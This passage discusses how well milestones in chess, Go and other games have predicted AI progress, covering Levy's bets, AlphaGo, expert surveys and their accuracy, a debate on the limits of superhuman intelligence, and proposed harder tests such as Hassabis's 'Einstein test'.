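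Levy saw no point in playing a formal match until 1977 because no program was good enough, according to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*. In 1978 he beat Chess 4.7, the strongest program of the day, 3½–1½ in Toronto. The program's one win was the first by a computer against a master, according to Regan's *Chess and Informatics* (2017). Levy won a second, five-year bet in 1984. Deep Thought beat him 4–0 in 1989, 21 years after McCarthy bet that a computer would do so within ten.

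Levy was less successful when his bet depended on the method a program would use. In 1974 he said that computers would never correctly play the ending of rook and pawn against rook. He won $100 from a team that could not start on the problem within a year, then made a similar bet with a Soviet programmer in 1977 and lost a case of whisky. Ken Thompson, the builder of Belle, had heard the 1974 remark and worked out that evening that a computer could solve the ending completely and store the answers in a table. Levy objected that this would mean looking too many moves ahead. His objection was a good reason to doubt the programs he knew, but a program using the table did not need to look ahead during play.

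Forecasts based on measured trends did better than hunches, though not perfectly. Regan records that Hsu and colleagues forecast in 1990 that a machine examining a billion positions a second would reach a rating of 3400. Deep Blue ran at a fifth of that speed. By the old rule that each extra half-move adds 200 points and takes about six times the computing, the slower speed should have lowered its rating by only about 180 points, to about 3220. But it scored 3½ out of six against Kasparov, who was then rated about 2800, and that score corresponds to a rating of about 2860. Six games are very few, but extrapolating the trend seems to have given the right winner and greatly exaggerated the margin.

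### Did AlphaGo come early?

AlphaGo's victory is the usual example of AI surprising the experts. On the eve of the match with Lee Sedol, Brundage questioned in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* whether the experts had ever agreed. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the strong Go program Crazy Stone, had expected such a win to take about ten more years. But Michael Bowling, whose team had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, told Brundage in 2015 that it would take five at most. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had simply extended the trend in the strength of Go programs and predicted 2015, one year too early. Nobody had surveyed the field properly, so the claim that the win came a decade early rests on the forecasts of a few well-known pessimists.

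Brundage also asked how much of AlphaGo's strength came from hardware. The largest version used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, far more than any earlier Go program. Across the versions that DeepMind tested, extra hardware alone raised the Elo rating from around 2200 to well over 3000, or from amateur to professional level. The smallest version, with 48 processors and one graphics processor, was at most slightly stronger than the best older programs. AlphaGo also had a large collection of human games to learn from and a team of 15 to 20 people, compared with one or two for Facebook's rival program. Brundage concluded that AlphaGo may not have beaten the trend after adjusting for these advantages.

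This raises b in the forecast of general AI. If a rich company can bring a victory forward by several years by paying for it, the date of the victory depends partly on the company's budget. But AlphaGo was also evidence that neural networks kept improving with more computing power, which has mattered a great deal since.

Unusually, Brundage said beforehand that the result would be more impressive if self-play alone proved enough, or if the same kind of networks could master other games. AlphaZero met both conditions within two years. It did not remove Brundage's other reservation, that DeepMind had found "general approaches for building narrow systems" rather than a general approach to building general systems.

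The research group AI Impacts has measured how long machines take to get from the level of a human beginner to above the best human. For chess, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) gives about 49 years, from 1957 to 2006. The end date is the first year in which the best program's rating, 2902 for Rybka, passed the best human rating. The paper does not use Deep Blue's victory as the end date because winning one match does not make a program the stronger player overall. For Go, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) gives more than 30 years, from some time before 1987 to 2017. Progress was much faster in classifying photographs, where AI Impacts (2020) estimates that machines took three years to get from an untrained person's level to a trained person's.

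The dates are rough. The starting point for chess comes from a diagram with no stated source, and Rybka's rating comes from a Swedish list of computers, so comparing it with a human rating is risky. Even if the count ended in 1997, though, it would still span 40 years.

Brundage drew nearly the opposite lesson from AlphaGo, that human players may occupy a narrow band in the range of possible skill. The two findings are compatible, because chess programs crossed the band slowly as computers slowly improved, while DeepMind could cross much of it in one project with existing hardware. A forecaster who sees a machine do some job at a beginner's level therefore can't tell from that alone whether mastery is three years away or 50. That depends on how quickly people can add computing, data and effort, and on whether these improve performance at the job.

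### What AI researchers expected

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of 352 machine learning researchers, conducted in May and June 2016, soon after AlphaGo beat Lee. The researchers were asked when AI would be able to reach each of 32 milestones. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that AI could reach each milestone by the date listed below.

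| Milestone | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | Pluribus beat professionals in 2019, though not at a tournament |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time | 2022 | AlphaStar came close in 2019 |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | DeepMind's Agent57 passed the usual human benchmark on a standard set of 57 games in 2020 |
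| Play a random computer game like a novice after ten minutes | 2028 | Unsettled; models were far below people early in 2026 but have improved quickly |
| Beat the best Go players after no more practice games than they have had | 2034 | No known success |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | Passed by 2026, when models were solving open research problems |
| Routinely find and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | Partly met in 2026, mostly for problems that people had posed |

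AlphaStar's result shows how the wording of a milestone can matter. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) note in *Forecasting AI Progress* that its play was mastery for most purposes, but that it did not meet the survey's requirement of beating the very best players.

The researchers were right to within a few years about the games that machines have mastered, but wrong by decades about mathematics. They missed again in 2023, when Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked about solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The combined forecast gave even odds of a solution within 27 years, but one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, was resolved after three. The question required a solution without further human help. Claude had such help on that proof, but many of OpenAI's October results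 needed only a single prompt.

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, checked the first survey after about six and a half years. The experts had expected nine of the milestones by then, and Levermore judged that ten had happened. Their Brier score was 0.21. This is the average squared gap between the probability given to an event and the result (1 if it happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. Levermore calls this fairly good, but it is not much better than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% to every question. The experts also made errors in opposite directions, which the total doesn't show. AI Impacts, which published the analysis, reports that AI had moved faster than forecast in writing and coding and slower in game playing and robotics.

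The surveys also asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The date for a 50% chance was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. It moved one year earlier between the first two surveys, when AlphaZero, Pluribus and AlphaStar appeared, and 13 years earlier between the second and third, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared.

This suggests that AI researchers learned little about general AI from game victories and a lot from language models. But they may have expected the victories, as they did the one at poker, and expected news should not change their forecasts much. The first survey also came after AlphaGo's match, so it can't show how that match affected opinion.

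The dates are not very reliable, because they depend on how the question is asked. In 2023, respondents asked for the year matching a given probability put even odds 17 years away, while those asked for the probability by a given year put them 34 years away. When the question was about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. These differences are larger than the 13-year shift, although wording doesn't explain that shift, since the surveys used the same questions each time.

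### Does chess show the limits of superior intelligence?

Some forecasters want to know what a machine smarter than people could do, as well as when it might arrive. Ted Sanders, who had argued that transformative AI by 2043 is less than 1% likely, used chess to explore the first question. In *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?* (ANI stands for artificial narrow intelligence), Sanders accepts that AlphaZero is far better at chess than people are. If all the world's grandmasters worked together and took a day to choose each move, he would bet his life savings on AlphaZero winning 100 games before they won one.

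But AlphaZero won by playing as people do, only better, and not by finding a secret way to win. It rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries. It controls the centre, protects its king and attacks weaknesses, and experts can see the point of most of its moves. It also could not overcome a large enough handicap. Sanders puts AlphaZero at about 3500 and a pawn at about 200 rating points. Starting without its queen would then reduce it to about 1500, and a grandmaster rated 2500 should beat it easily. By the Elo formula, AlphaZero would score about one point in 317 games. This arithmetic assumes that each missing pawn's worth of material lowers the rating by the same amount, which is doubtful for so big a handicap, but the general point does not depend on the exact figures.

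Sanders expects general AI to be similar. If asked to design a fusion power plant, it would start from known approaches, run imperfect simulations and do experiments. It would do all of this more efficiently than people, but within the same physical limits.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of superhuman AI, replied that the answer depends on the choice of chess as the example. Even the cleverest player can't beat a short program at tic-tac-toe, because the game leaves no room for greater ability. At the other extreme, modern Russia could easily conquer the Earth of the 11th century. Yudkowsky placed chess between the two but much nearer tic-tac-toe. He thought weaker minds were at a greater disadvantage in complicated and poorly understood domains.

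Go gives this some support. Another commenter pointed out that Go programs play openings that people used to think were bad, such as early corner invasions, and that human players have adopted them. Go allows more strategies than chess, and machines found more that people had missed. Even so, a strong player with a big enough handicap can beat the best Go programs.

Another reply drew the opposite conclusion from Yudkowsky's, arguing that the returns to intelligence might diminish sooner in a complicated domain, so that being much cleverer helps less. The example of Russia also includes an entire modern economy. It is much less obvious that 200 people who arrived in the 11th century with modern knowledge but no equipment would conquer anything.

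Board games cannot settle this, because they vary only one of the disputed factors, the number of possible strategies. That number grows from tic-tac-toe to chess to Go, but a program can always test a strategy exactly and at almost no cost. Yudkowsky's claim is partly about domains that people understand poorly, where testing may require slow and expensive experiments. A cleverer experimenter would need fewer experiments, but we cannot tell from AlphaZero's record how many fewer. Sanders's evidence supports the narrower conclusion that being far better at a task does not remove the limits the task imposes.

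### Milestones that would tell a forecaster more

A good milestone is one that systems seldom reach unless general AI is near, which in the formula means a low b. Everybody should be able to tell whether a system has reached it, which is easy with chess. It should also involve the ability the forecaster cares about, not a proxy that accompanies the ability only in people, and there should be no easy way around it. In 1984 a publisher released *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a collection of odd prose by a program called Racter. A forecaster whose milestone was the first published book by a machine would have had to count it, although readers were interested mainly because a machine had written it.

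A scale is usually more useful than a single threshold because it shows progress before the threshold is reached. METR's time horizons and the Remote Labor Index are two such scales.

Demis Hassabis has proposed two much harder tests, one of which is to invent a game. He wrote in March 2026 that finding a new Go strategy was impressive, but that true invention would mean creating a game as deep and elegant as Go. The system would have to work out what makes a game worth playing without being given a score to maximise, which answers the main objection to chess as a milestone. But the result would be hard to judge. Players might need decades to learn how deep a new game is, and a program could generate a million games and leave people to find the good one.

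Hassabis's other proposal is to train an AI on human knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it can come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. HotNews.ro's *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea* (2026) reports that he described this "Einstein test" in New Delhi in February 2026, when he expected general AI in five to eight years. Mint's *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically* reports that he told an interviewer later that year that he expected it in two to three. Physicists know the answer, so they could judge the result much more easily than they could judge a new game. The testers would have to keep all later physics out of the training data and avoid giving hints in their question. They would also have chosen the problem themselves, whereas part of Einstein's achievement was recognising that gravity needed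 a new theory.

The test is so hard that almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed it, so a system's failure would be only weak evidence that general AI is far off. Suppose a system has a 20% chance of passing if general AI is near and a 0.5% chance if it is far off. A forecaster who starts with a 10% chance that general AI is near would raise it to 82% after a pass, but lower it only to 8% after a failure.

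Forecasters who want to learn something from both a pass and a failure need an easier test. They might collect vague complaints, like the one about the shop that is losing customers, after the system is finished and test it on those. If systems passed 80% of the time when general AI was near and 10% when it was far off, a pass would raise the same forecast to 47% and a failure would cut it to about 2%.
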